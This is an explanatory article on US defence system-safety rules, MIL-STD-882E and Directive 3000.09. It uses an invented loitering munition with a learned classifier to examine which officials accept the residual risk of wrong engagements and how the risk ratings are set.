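# Who accepts residual risk for autonomous weapons under MIL-STD-882E and DoD Directive 3000.09

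## The two approvals and the officials who give them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Before the US military can use one, officials may have to give two separate approvals. Under the Department of Defense's engineering standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), an official in charge of buying the weapon accepts, hazard by hazard, the risk that the engineers could not remove. Under the department's policy Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), three senior Pentagon officials have to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

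An invented weapon, the example munition, shows why it matters which official accepts which risk. It is a single-use loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then flies into it. A learned classifier (software that has learned from examples what an armoured vehicle looks like) picks the target and starts the attack with no further input from the operator. Suppose it attacks the wrong thing once in every 2,000 engagements, and the fleet will carry out 1,000 engagements over its life. The expected number of wrong attacks is then 0.5, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 39%. Several officials will have signed papers before this weapon reaches a unit, but it is not obvious that any of them will have accepted that 39% risk.

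### System safety and its vocabulary

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for ways a system could accidentally cause harm and reduces them. The Department of Defense defines its goal as acceptable risk, rather than zero risk, within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost over the whole life of the system.

A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that causes unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property, or the environment. Suppose the example munition's fuze can arm while a soldier is still carrying the munition. The fuze defect is the hazard, and a resulting explosion would be the mishap. The risk combines how severe the explosion would be with how likely it is.

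MIL-STD-882E sets out eight steps. The programme documents its approach, identifies the hazards, rates the risk of each, lists possible fixes, puts the chosen ones in place, checks that they work, gets an official to accept the remaining risk, and monitors the hazards for as long as the weapon is in service. The standard ranks fixes in order of preference. For the fuze, the best fix is a different design that cannot arm on the ground. Next are a change that makes early arming less likely, an added safety device such as a lock that opens only in flight, and a warning light, in that order. Training and printed cautions come last, and the Department advises programmes not to rely on them alone where a mishap could kill or seriously injure someone. The programme keeps the record in a hazard tracking system open to both the contractor and the government.

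Residual risk is the risk that remains once the programme has reduced the hazard as far as it is going to. The term is common among safety engineers, but the standard does not define it, though it does define initial risk, target risk and the "event risk" of a particular test or fielding. Risk acceptance is a named official's signed decision to expose people, equipment or the environment to a known residual risk. The decision has to come before the exposure, so one munition can need several acceptances, such as one for a live-fire test and another for fielding.

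MIL-STD-882E sets no general threshold for acceptable risk. The Department defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". How much risk is acceptable therefore depends heavily on who that authority is, and a programme has to look outside the standard to find out.

### Why a separate instruction names the officials

The Department's 5000-series instructions, its internal rules for buying weapons, set out which officials accept which risks. MIL-STD-882E probably leaves this to the instructions because the standard takes effect through contracts. A programme office writes it into a contract, and the contractor then has to follow it. (If the contract lists no particular tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory.) A contract can require a company to analyse a fuze, but it is poorly suited to telling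 an assistant secretary of the Army which risks to sign for. An instruction can do that directly because it binds the Department's own staff.

The split also lets the Pentagon move its rules between instructions without revising the engineering method, and it has done so. In 2012 the list of officials was in Instruction 5000.02, which is quoted in a presentation in the archive of NDIA, a defence industry association. By November 2020 the list was in Instruction 5000.88, where the Department of Defense (2020) named the same three levels of official, with more senior officials accepting higher risks. That instruction also makes the method compulsory inside the government by requiring a programme's lead systems engineer to use MIL-STD-882E and to document that the right official accepted each risk. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 of 27 September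 2023 as the standard's current version, and the scope paragraph now refers to the "applicable" 5000-series instruction without giving a number.

The method is much older than learned classifiers. The first MIL-STD-882 dates from 15 July 1969, and the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) replaced it as version A. Version C came out in 1993, and version D was the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000). The 2012 revision, version E, brought back detailed task descriptions, which government and industry had asked for, and added techniques for software safety. In a 2024 presentation, DeLuca reported that a working group's assessment of 882E had found 62 gaps, and said that the Air Force would prepare an 882F if the reviewers recommended it and the Department approved.

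### Directive 3000.09 and its three classes of weapon

Directive 3000.09 has a narrower purpose, which is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. "Engagement risk" here means the probability and consequences of an unintended engagement. For the example munition, the 1 in 2,000 figure is the probability part of this risk.

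The directive uses "failure" broadly, to include jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions and coding errors. If a decoy fools the munition's classifier, that counts as a failure even if the code runs as intended.

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the original directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its core has changed little since. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists days after its release, had the same purpose as the current one and nearly the same definition of an autonomous weapon, except that it had "human operator" where the current text has "operator". Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the reissue of 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* cites as reasons a requirement to reissue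 directives within certain periods and a decade of changes in the Department and the world. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office dealt with emerging capabilities, told reporters that the new text was "not a major policy change" and that it prohibits no particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The 2023 version did add a working group to support the three officials in their reviews.

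The 2023 text may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The 2023 text classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. With a "fire and forget" missile, for example, a pilot chooses a particular tank, and the missile homes in on it without help after launch.

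An autonomous weapon can also select targets. The example munition is autonomous because its operator launches it without choosing a vehicle. Sending out a weapon that looks for armoured vehicles does not count as choosing a target under the directive's glossary. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class of target or a single model of tank is not.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An example is a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can cut it off. Supervision does not make the gun semi-autonomous, though people often confuse the terms, as Just Security has criticized. A weapon's class matters because some weapons, including certain supervised defensive ones, do not need the senior review.

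### Who reports to whom

The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War, and its head, Pete Hegseth, uses the title Secretary of War. The standard and the directive both use the older name, so the relevant offices are listed below under their older titles.

| Office | What it does | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Program manager | Runs one acquisition programme | Program executive officer |
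| Program executive officer (PEO) | Oversees a group of programmes | Component acquisition executive |
| Component acquisition executive (CAE) | Top acquisition official of a military department or agency | In a military department, that department's secretary |
| Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force | Heads the military department that develops the weapon | Secretary of Defense |
| Under Secretaries of Defense for Policy, for Research and Engineering, and for Acquisition and Sustainment | Run parts of the Pentagon's central staff; take part in the senior review | Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense |
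| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Second most senior military officer; takes part in the senior review | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Deputy Secretary of Defense | Second in command of the Department; can waive the senior review in urgent cases | Secretary of Defense |

When a military department is buying a weapon, the officials who accept its risk and the senior officials who review it report through separate chains. The program manager's chain runs up through the military department, while the reviewers belong to the central staff and the Joint Chiefs. The chains meet only at the Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary, who ranks immediately after the Secretary under the U.S. Code.

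The user representative is the command or agency that represents the forces who will use the weapon or, in a test, the one responsible for the people and equipment at risk. It is outside the program manager's reporting line and takes part at a level equivalent to that of the official who accepts the risk.

The second row of the table is changing. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would take over from the program executive offices (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). Under the U.S. Code, the program manager now reports to the portfolio executive unless the acquisition executive above them directs otherwise. The Army has created six of these posts (ExecutiveGov, *Army Acquisition Reform Expands Workforce Authority*), and one of them has a further layer of executives under it (Kienzle, 2026, *Portfolio Acquisition Fires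 Activates Three Capability Program Executives (CPEs)*). The 2020 text of Instruction 5000.88 uses only the old title.

Unmanned systems also now have their own "direct reporting portfolio manager", which Hegseth created by memo, as Williams (2026) reported in July in *Under new management*. The manager answers directly to senior leadership, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects most acquisition funding and execution to stay with the military departments. If so, the example munition would still have a program manager within a military department. In the Army, that program manager might soon answer to a new portfolio executive for autonomy, a post that the acting Army secretary ordered on 1 October 2026.

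### Accepting a risk and approving a weapon

An official who accepts a residual risk takes responsibility for a known risk that remains in the weapon. The official signs a document that describes a hazard in a particular configuration of the weapon and rates its risk, and by signing agrees to expose people to that hazard. If the weapon's fuze is later found to arm early more often than estimated, someone has to accept the revised risk.

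Approving a weapon means finding that it meets stated criteria. Under Directive 3000.09, the three officials "will verify that" it does, for instance that the design addresses and minimises the probability and consequences of failures. They then approve or reject the weapon as a whole. Accepting a risk means knowing about a hazard and going ahead anyway, as a buyer does who moves into a house knowing that the cellar floods.

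The two approvals are not fully separate, because a reviewer can hardly judge whether a design minimises failures without some view of how much risk remains. DoD Directive 3000.09 defines minimising in its glossary as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The glossary entry does not identify who decides what level is acceptable.

The example munition would need both approvals, because neither replaces the other. The directive's approvals supplement the requirements in other policies, and the directive also requires a weapon's designers to address system safety in accordance with MIL-STD-882E.

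## Deciding whether a wrong engagement counts as a mishap

An official can only accept a risk that somebody has written down. A condition belongs in the programme's hazard tracking system, or hazard log, if it could lead to a mishap. The programme therefore has to decide whether a wrong attack by the example munition is a mishap before anyone estimates how severe or likely one would be. If its engineers decide that it isn't, the log will cover the fuze, the battery and the launch tube, and nobody in the program manager's chain will sign to accept the risk from the classifier.

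A programme can also count some wrong attacks as mishaps and leave out others, which changes the recorded risk. Suppose one in five of the munition's wrong attacks hits a friendly vehicle and the rest hit civilian vehicles. A programme that logs only friendly fire would record a rate of 1 in 10,000 engagements instead of 1 in 2,000. With no change to the weapon, the chance of at least one logged event over the life of the fleet would drop from about 39% to about 10%.

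### What each definition covers

MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional harm, and it sets no limit on whose death or property counts. Under Directive 3000.09, an unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Collateral damage also counts as an unintended engagement if it exceeds what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and the commander's intent.

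Each definition therefore covers some events that the other does not. A fuze that explodes in a soldier's hands causes a mishap, even though the weapon has not engaged a target. If the munition dives at a bus, misses and fails to explode, that is an unintended engagement but not a mishap, because nobody was hurt. The defect behind the attack would still belong in the hazard log, since a hazard only has to be capable of leading to a mishap, and the same defect could kill someone if the next warhead explodes.

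The directive also uses the term "failure", which means an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. Human Rights Watch (2023) reads the directive's list of possible causes of failure as recognizing the weaknesses and risks of autonomous weapons. A failure can be harmless, as when the classifier overlooks an enemy tank. A hazard can also exist without any failure. For example, the blast from a launcher can injure a bystander even when every part works as designed.

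The two vocabularies come closest in the directive's definition of "weapon system safety rules". These are guidance for personnel on safety issues that present "significant mishap risk". Their aim is freedom from conditions that can cause unintended death, injury or damage, which is nearly the standard's definition of safety. The directive does not define "mishap", so the word probably has its usual system safety meaning. But where the directive sets out the duties of people who use these weapons, it lists the safety rules, the law of war and the rules of engagement as separate items. It apparently treats weapon safety and lawful targeting as different subjects, though a single event can involve both.

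### Four wrong attacks

| What happens | Mishap? | Unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| The munition hits a friendly vehicle | Yes | Yes |
| It hits a civilian truck | Yes on the wording, but open to dispute | Yes |
| It hits a valid target with excessive collateral damage | Yes if nobody foresaw the harm; otherwise probably not | Yes |
| It works as designed, but the commander misjudged the area | Probably | Probably |

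Suppose the classifier mistakes an American armoured ambulance for an enemy troop carrier. The resulting deaths are unintended, because the people who launched the munition meant to kill an enemy crew. The harm falls on the Department's own personnel and equipment, which the standard's foreword expressly covers, so this is the least controversial mishap of the four. It is also an unintended engagement, because no commander wanted to target the ambulance.

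The same reasoning applies to the civilian truck, but here it is unclear whom the standard protects. In the foreword to the 2000 edition, the Department of Defense committed to protecting "private and public personnel" from accidental death, while the 2012 foreword has only "personnel". The foreword does not bind contractors, however, and the binding text requires programmes to consider potential impacts on "the public" when they identify hazards. The standard does not define "the public". An engineer could read it as Americans living near a test range, although the same paragraph covers the weapon's whole life cycle and its operational environment, which for a munition is a battlefield.

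Suppose a munition hits the intended enemy tank, but the explosion kills a family in the next house. If the damage is excessive, the directive counts this as an unintended engagement. The glossary is unclear about whether the damage must exceed all three limits or only one, which could matter when a commander sets a stricter limit than the law. Whether the engagement is also a mishap depends on what people knew beforehand. If nobody knew the house was occupied, or the warhead threw fragments farther than its designers had calculated, the deaths were unintentional in any ordinary sense.

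If the commander expected the deaths and went ahead, the wording is harder to apply, because a person can foresee a death without wanting it. The history of the definitions suggests that such deaths don't count as mishaps. Rodriguez (2012) told an industry conference in the presentation *MIL-STD-882E* that the drafters had put "unplanned" into the definition of a hazard to emphasise that mishaps are typically unplanned. They made an exception for environmental harm, which counts even if it comes from a planned event, so that environmental specialists could use the same method. Under a literal reading, foreseen damage to a wetland from a planned strike is therefore a mishap, even though the foreseen deaths in the house probably are not.

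In the last case, the commander sends the munition to an area that is supposed to hold only enemy armour, but an allied unit has moved in overnight. The munition correctly recognises one of the unit's vehicles as armoured and destroys it. Nobody intended the allied deaths, so the event fits the definition of a mishap. The engineers can't attribute it to user error alone, because the standard requires them to consider human interfaces and intended use when identifying hazards. The munition's inability to tell allied armour from enemy armour is a condition that could lead to this event.

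Whether it is an unintended engagement depends on how one describes the commander's intent. The commander meant to attack enemy armour, and these vehicles were not the enemy's. But the commander also meant the munition to attack whatever armour it found there, and it did. On the second description the vehicles were intended targets, so someone could argue that the event is neither an unintended engagement nor a mishap. The first description seems closer to the directive's purpose, because the Department of Defense included human error and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, and a weapon that performs as designed can still be unable to perform as intended.

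### Friendly fire and civilian harm in other Pentagon rules

The Pentagon already handles friendly fire partly as a safety matter. Department of Defense Instruction 6055.07, *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), provides for both a safety investigation and a legal investigation of friendly fire incidents. It also requires the military departments to apply lessons from past safety data when developing new weapons. For naval aviation, the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3750.6R* (2007) required reports of friendly fire hazards and listed them alongside near-collisions in the air and bird strikes.

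These rules support counting the engagement of the ambulance as a mishap, especially since MIL-STD-882E lists Instruction 6055.07 among its applicable documents. They are weaker evidence about what a programme must analyse in advance, because a reporting rule applies once something has gone wrong, and investigators may look into an event that no engineer entered in a hazard log.

The evidence is mixed on whether a wrong engagement that harms civilians counts as a mishap. Instruction 6055.07 aims to protect the Department of Defense's personnel from "accidental" death, but its policy of protecting the public from death, injury or property damage caused by the Department's activities is not limited to accidents. Read broadly, the policy on the public covers a civilian truck driver in a war zone. But the Department also has a separate policy for civilians harmed in military operations, Instruction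 3000.17 of December 2023. In a report to Congress, the Department of War describes this instruction as supporting commanders in carrying out the law of war's protections and responding when harm occurs. That work falls mainly to commands in the field, whereas an acquisition programme keeps the hazard log.

The Department then brought civilian harm into the safety standard as well. An item in the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which the secretary of defense issued in August 2022, ordered an update of MIL-STD-882E, and Change 1 of September 2023 was the result. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the change made three additions on this subject:

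- The foreword now includes mitigating the risk of civilian harm among the Department's commitments.
- The definitions now include "civilian harm", meaning civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects that result from military operations during hostilities.
- Civilian harm requirements now appear among the examples of requirements that a programme has to identify and write into its specifications.

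The changes that Hales listed do not include a new definition of "mishap". The drafters gave civilian harm its own term when they revised the text, but that does not necessarily mean they saw it as something other than a mishap. The new term also covers harm that a commander foresees and accepts, so they would have needed it even if they thought every accidental civilian death was a mishap.

The order behind the change called for system safety reviews of future weapons to incorporate features such as "pre-planned post-launch abort", the ability to call off a weapon already in flight. The obvious use of an abort feature is to stop an attack that is about to hit the wrong thing, and it would help little with a hazard such as a leaking battery. System safety reviews must therefore have been expected to deal with at least some wrong attacks. However, the plan put target misidentification under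 a different objective from the one that produced Change 1, as Hales also shows.

The Pentagon officials responsible for system safety have since connected wrong engagements to system safety. Their presentation *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) lists Directive 3000.09 among the policies that support civilian harm mitigation. It also describes the positive identification of targets as something engineers can improve, for instance by combining sensors. The presentation is not binding, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that a misidentified truck has nothing to do with system safety.

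Guidance on unmanned systems tends to support the same conclusion. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists issues that could create safety problems in autonomous systems. One is that a system might cause unintended harm to complete its mission, and the guide refers readers to its table of example mishaps for this issue. Such harm can occur while the system is working as designed, much as the example munition is when it attacks a truck that its classifier has labelled as a tank.

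The guide consists largely of "precepts", general rules for designing, managing and operating unmanned systems safely. If a programme does not apply one of them, the Department of Defense advises that the appropriate risk acceptance authority review and approve the resulting contribution to risk. The guide uses the word "should", so this approval is recommended but not required, and the guide does not change the authorities in Directive 3000.09.

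### Where the requirement to assess autonomy and AI comes from

AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E "Standard Practice for System Safety"*, an unofficial reference page for people who work in defence acquisition, states that hazards and risks of autonomy, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapon systems "must be assessed as part of the System Safety process". The page gives no source for this sentence, which would otherwise seem to settle much of the question. The sentence does not appear in the standard's scope paragraph, which the page reproduces, though a reader could easily take it for part of the standard.

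The official basis is spread over several documents that differ in force. MIL-STD-882E covers hazards in all kinds of hardware and software, and classifies software functions partly by their degree of autonomy. Contracts make it binding on companies, and the Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.88, *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), makes its method binding on the Department's own engineers. The instruction's system safety section does not mention autonomy or AI, and covers them only because it applies to defence systems in general.

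The documents that mention AI in connection with system safety are mostly advisory. The 2021 guide adds detail on autonomy and AI to the tasks in MIL-STD-882E, but the Department of Defense intended it to help engineers without dictating specific solutions. The Department's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) had already linked unmanned systems to the standard. On a web page about system safety, the Department calls it imperative to develop the discipline further to deal with autonomous systems and AI, and commits itself to systems that are safe for the public as well as for its own forces. These statements set a general direction, so a programme could not violate them in any definite way.

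Directive 3000.09 makes MIL-STD-882E mandatory for weapons, including both their hardware and software. This requirement applies whether a weapon needs the senior review or is exempt from it. So the "must" on AcqNotes is correct for the example munition, though the authority for it is the directive.

The directive requires the programme to use the 882E process, but neither the directive nor the system safety section of Instruction 5000.88 lists an attack on the wrong target as a hazard that every programme has to log. A program manager could follow the process faithfully for the fuze and the battery, leave the classifier's errors to the test programme, and believe they had met the requirement.

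### Whether the programme should log it

The simplest argument for counting wrong engagements as mishaps is that the deaths are unintentional, which is all the definition of a mishap requires. A second argument is that the directive ties the amount of system safety a weapon needs to "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", which would be odd if wrong engagements lay outside system safety. The Department of Defense also made the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing safety certification standards, with particular attention to the risk of unintended engagements.

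MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap in broad terms, which weakens the case for excluding wrong engagements. Someone arguing for exclusion can fairly reply that the clause also covers anti-tamper features and cybersecurity, that the directive deals with accuracy mainly through testing, and that an order to follow the standard cannot change what it means by a mishap. But these points help only if the standard's own definition is narrow.

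The better argument against inclusion is that engineers are not competent to judge targeting, which belongs to military operations and the law of war. A commander decides where and when to attack and weighs the danger to civilians against the military value of the target, and no engineer can do that years in advance. The same munition might be fairly safe over an empty desert front and very dangerous on the edge of a town. The standard developed around accidents to the Department's own people and property, and Instruction 5000.88 applies the method to "environment, safety, and occupational health" risks, a phrase that fits toxic fuel much better than a misidentified truck. Engineers who tried to log every way an attack can go wrong might end up listing the risks of war in general.

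This argument is convincing for collateral damage that a commander foresees, but much less so for the classifier's mistakes. When a pilot picks the wrong vehicle, the error is the pilot's. The example munition's operator never picks a vehicle, so a wrong choice comes from the training data, the design and the testing, all of which the programme controls. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers developmental testing, likewise states that systems that act physically without human control shift safety responsibilities and risks from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. If the responsibility moves to the programme but the hazard log isn't updated, the acceptance process no longer covers the risk.

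A program manager may have a practical reason to prefer the narrow reading, under which a wrong engagement isn't a mishap. A wrong engagement can kill people, so its risk could be rated serious or high, and accepting a risk at those levels requires a more senior official's signature. The Pentagon could settle the question by adding a sentence to the next edition of the standard. According to *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), the Pentagon's AI office is a specialist member of the working group considering a revision.

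Until then, the broad reading fits the texts better for friendly and civilian vehicles, and a programme can adopt it without taking over the commander's job. For the example munition, the log entry would list the hazard as a classifier that can label something other than enemy armour as a target, and the mishap as the death of people in or near the mislabelled object. The allied unit that moved in overnight would need a second entry because the classifier makes no error in that case. The hazard there is that the munition attacks any armour it finds, including allied armour. The programme can reduce that hazard with a friend-or-foe signal or a smaller search area, but it cannot know how carefully a future commander will check the map.

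## Rating the risk of a machine-learning targeting function

Once the classifier hazard is in the log, the programme has to rate its risk as high, serious, medium or low. The rating determines how senior an official must accept the risk. MIL-STD-882E has two rating procedures, and both apply to the example munition. The general procedure combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. The software procedure starts from how much control the software has over the weapon.

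The rating tables below follow the Department of Defense's 2012 text. Change 1 probably did not alter them, since the list of changes Hales presented includes none to these tables.

### Severity and probability

| Severity category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
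| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Under $100,000 |

A mishap falls into a severity category if it meets any one of the category's criteria, which include environmental damage. A munition that flies into an occupied vehicle could kill someone, and one possible death is enough to make a wrong engagement catastrophic, the highest category. A wrong attack on a truck with one driver therefore has the same severity as a wrong attack on a bus with forty passengers. A smaller warhead would lower the category only if it could no longer kill, so the risk rating for this hazard depends entirely on probability.

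MIL-STD-882E describes each probability level in words, once for the life of an individual item and once for a whole fleet. An appendix adds numerical bounds.

| Probability level | Individual item | Fleet | Numerical bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
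| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one can assume it won't occur | Unlikely, but possible | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |

A probability on the boundary between two levels belongs to the more frequent one, so exactly 1 in 1,000 is occasional. A sixth level, eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that level.

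MIL-STD-882E's verbal definitions of the probability levels are mandatory, but its numerical definitions are only an example. The one probability figure in the mandatory text is for "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A programme must document any numerical definitions it uses. The Department of Defense generally prefers numbers to verbal ratings where representative data exist.

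Most of the probability bands span a factor of ten, but remote spans a factor of a thousand. A munition that attacks the wrong thing once in 1,100 engagements and one that does so once in 900,000 would both be rated remote, although over 1,000 engagements the first would average about 0.9 wrong attacks and the second about 0.001. A programme also gets little reward for improving its classifier within such a wide band. The example munition, at 1 in 2,000, would have to become about 500 times more reliable before its probability level changed.

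The matrix turns severity and probability into a risk level:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

At 1 in 2,000 per munition, the probability of a wrong engagement is rated remote, and a catastrophic mishap with remote probability is a serious risk. This rating does not depend much on how often a wrong engagement kills someone. If only half of wrong engagements did, the probability of a fatal mishap would be 1 in 4,000, which is still remote.

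### How the unit of exposure changes the rating

Under the same bounds, however, the fleet's 39% chance of at least one wrong attack would be rated frequent because it is well above 1 in 10, and the risk would be high.

The appendix lets a programme count mishaps against several units of exposure, including the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours and years of service. The table below applies four units to the munition. It assumes that every flight lasts 20 minutes and ends in an attack, and that the fleet's 1,000 attacks are spread evenly over ten years.

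| Unit of exposure | Probability or rate of a wrong attack | Level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One munition | 1 in 2,000 | Remote | Serious |
| One flight hour | About 1 in 667 | Occasional | High |
| One year of fleet service | About 1 in 20 | Probable | High |
| The whole life of the fleet | About 39% | Frequent | High |

Every row describes the same munition, but the unit used for the rate can change who accepts the risk, because a serious risk goes to the program executive officer's level and a high risk goes to the component acquisition executive. If each flight lasted 40 minutes instead of 20, the rate would fall to about 1 in 1,333 per flight hour and the risk would drop to serious, even though the fleet would attack just as many wrong vehicles.

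MIL-STD-882E supports a serious rating better than a high one. Each munition attacks only once, so its lifetime probability of a wrong attack is 1 in 2,000, which is in the standard's numerical range for "remote". The fleet wording leads to the same level. The fleet would make an average of 0.5 wrong attacks over its whole life, which fits "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur" much better than "continuously experienced". The high ratings in the table appear only when someone applies the numerical bounds to flight hours, a year of fleet service or the fleet's lifetime total instead of to one munition. Version D of the standard also weighs against those uses, because it tied the bounds to the life of an individual item.

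The serious rating depends on the fleet being small. With 10,000 engagements, the expected number of wrong attacks would be five. A hazard that "will occur several times" is occasional in the fleet column, so the risk would be high, even though the hazard would still be remote for each individual munition. The standard does not specify which column applies when the two give different levels. A footnote in the appendix only advises programmes to define the fleet size.

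Rating by individual item also favours single-use weapons. If one reusable drone carried the same classifier and made all 1,000 attacks, its lifetime chance of at least one wrong attack would be 39%, and the risk would be rated high. People on the ground would face the same danger from that drone as from 1,000 single-use weapons. A careful programme would therefore record the fleet figure next to the individual one, even if it rates the hazard as serious.

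The 39% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when every munition carries the same classifier. If one munition misclassifies a truck, the next probably will too. If wrong attacks came in batches of ten, the expected number would still be 0.5, but the chance of having any would drop to about 5%. The matrix rating would be the same in both cases, because the probability per munition would still be 1 in 2,000.

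A programme can also lower a rating by splitting a hazard into several log entries, because each entry gets its own rating. If a classifier caused one wrong attack in 500 engagements, the probability would be occasional and the risk high. If the programme split that entry into errors at night, in snow and in towns, each causing one wrong attack in 1,500 engagements, the probability of each would be remote and the risk serious.

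Military departments and agencies can formally approve a matrix different from the one in MIL-STD-882E. In a supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, the U.S. Air Force treats what the standard calls a serious risk as medium. That matrix applies only to the test centre, but because matrices can differ, an official who reads "medium" on a form needs to know which one the engineers used.

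### The separate procedure for software

Under MIL-STD-882E, programmes cannot assess software risk by severity and probability alone. The Department of Defense reasons that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine at best and cannot be estimated from historical data, because most software is specific to one application.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic software failures. Because hardware parts fail at random, for instance from radiation, engineers can measure how often a type of part breaks. A coding mistake causes a failure every time the triggering conditions occur, until engineers change the design. The software's failure rate therefore depends on how often those conditions arise. Khlaaf considers methods built around the failure of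 individual hardware parts unsuitable for machine learning, and recommends building on system-level frameworks such as MIL-STD-882E.

A learned classifier is a partial exception, because its developers can measure an error rate by running it on thousands of labelled images and counting the mistakes, which they could not do for most software. But that rate is for those images, and the 1 in 2,000 figure likewise describes the munition together with a particular mix of places and vehicles.

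In place of probability, the software procedure uses five control categories:

- Autonomous software controls hardware that could cause harm, with no possibility of a safe intervention to prevent the mishap.
- Semi-autonomous software controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. The category also covers displays that tell an operator to act immediately.
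- Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that someone or something else has to complete, with several independent protections against each hazardous condition. It also covers software that supplies safety-critical information with similar protections.
- Influential software gives operators safety-related information, but they do not have to act on it to avoid a mishap.
- Software with no safety impact neither controls such hardware nor provides safety information.

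The control category and the severity together give a software criticality index, on which 1 is the most critical:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

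The index sets the level of rigor, the depth of analysis and testing the software needs. It also sets the risk that the programme has to record if it doesn't specify or complete those tasks.

| Index | Level of rigor tasks | Risk if the tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
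| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None | Not a safety matter |

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives more detailed guidance on carrying out these tasks.

The example munition's classifier starts an attack that nothing can stop, so the software is autonomous. Combined with a catastrophic severity, that gives it an index of 1. If the program does not complete all the tasks for index 1, the program manager must decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept a high risk.

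Directive 3000.09 uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons whose operators select the targets, but the standard uses it for software that an independent mechanism can override in time. If the programme added a reliable way to abort an attack, the munition would still be an autonomous weapon under the directive, but its software might count as semi-autonomous under the standard. The index would still be 1, so the abort feature would not reduce the required work, though it could make the munition safer.

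An index of 1 does not mean that the design is unacceptable or that the risk is high. It means that the programme has to do more work before it can rate the risk. A non-binding appendix suggests how to rate any defects that the work turns up, again without probabilities:

- The risk is high if a software defect can lead directly to a catastrophic mishap.
- It is serious if only one independent interlock or human action stands in the way.
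- It is medium if there are two.

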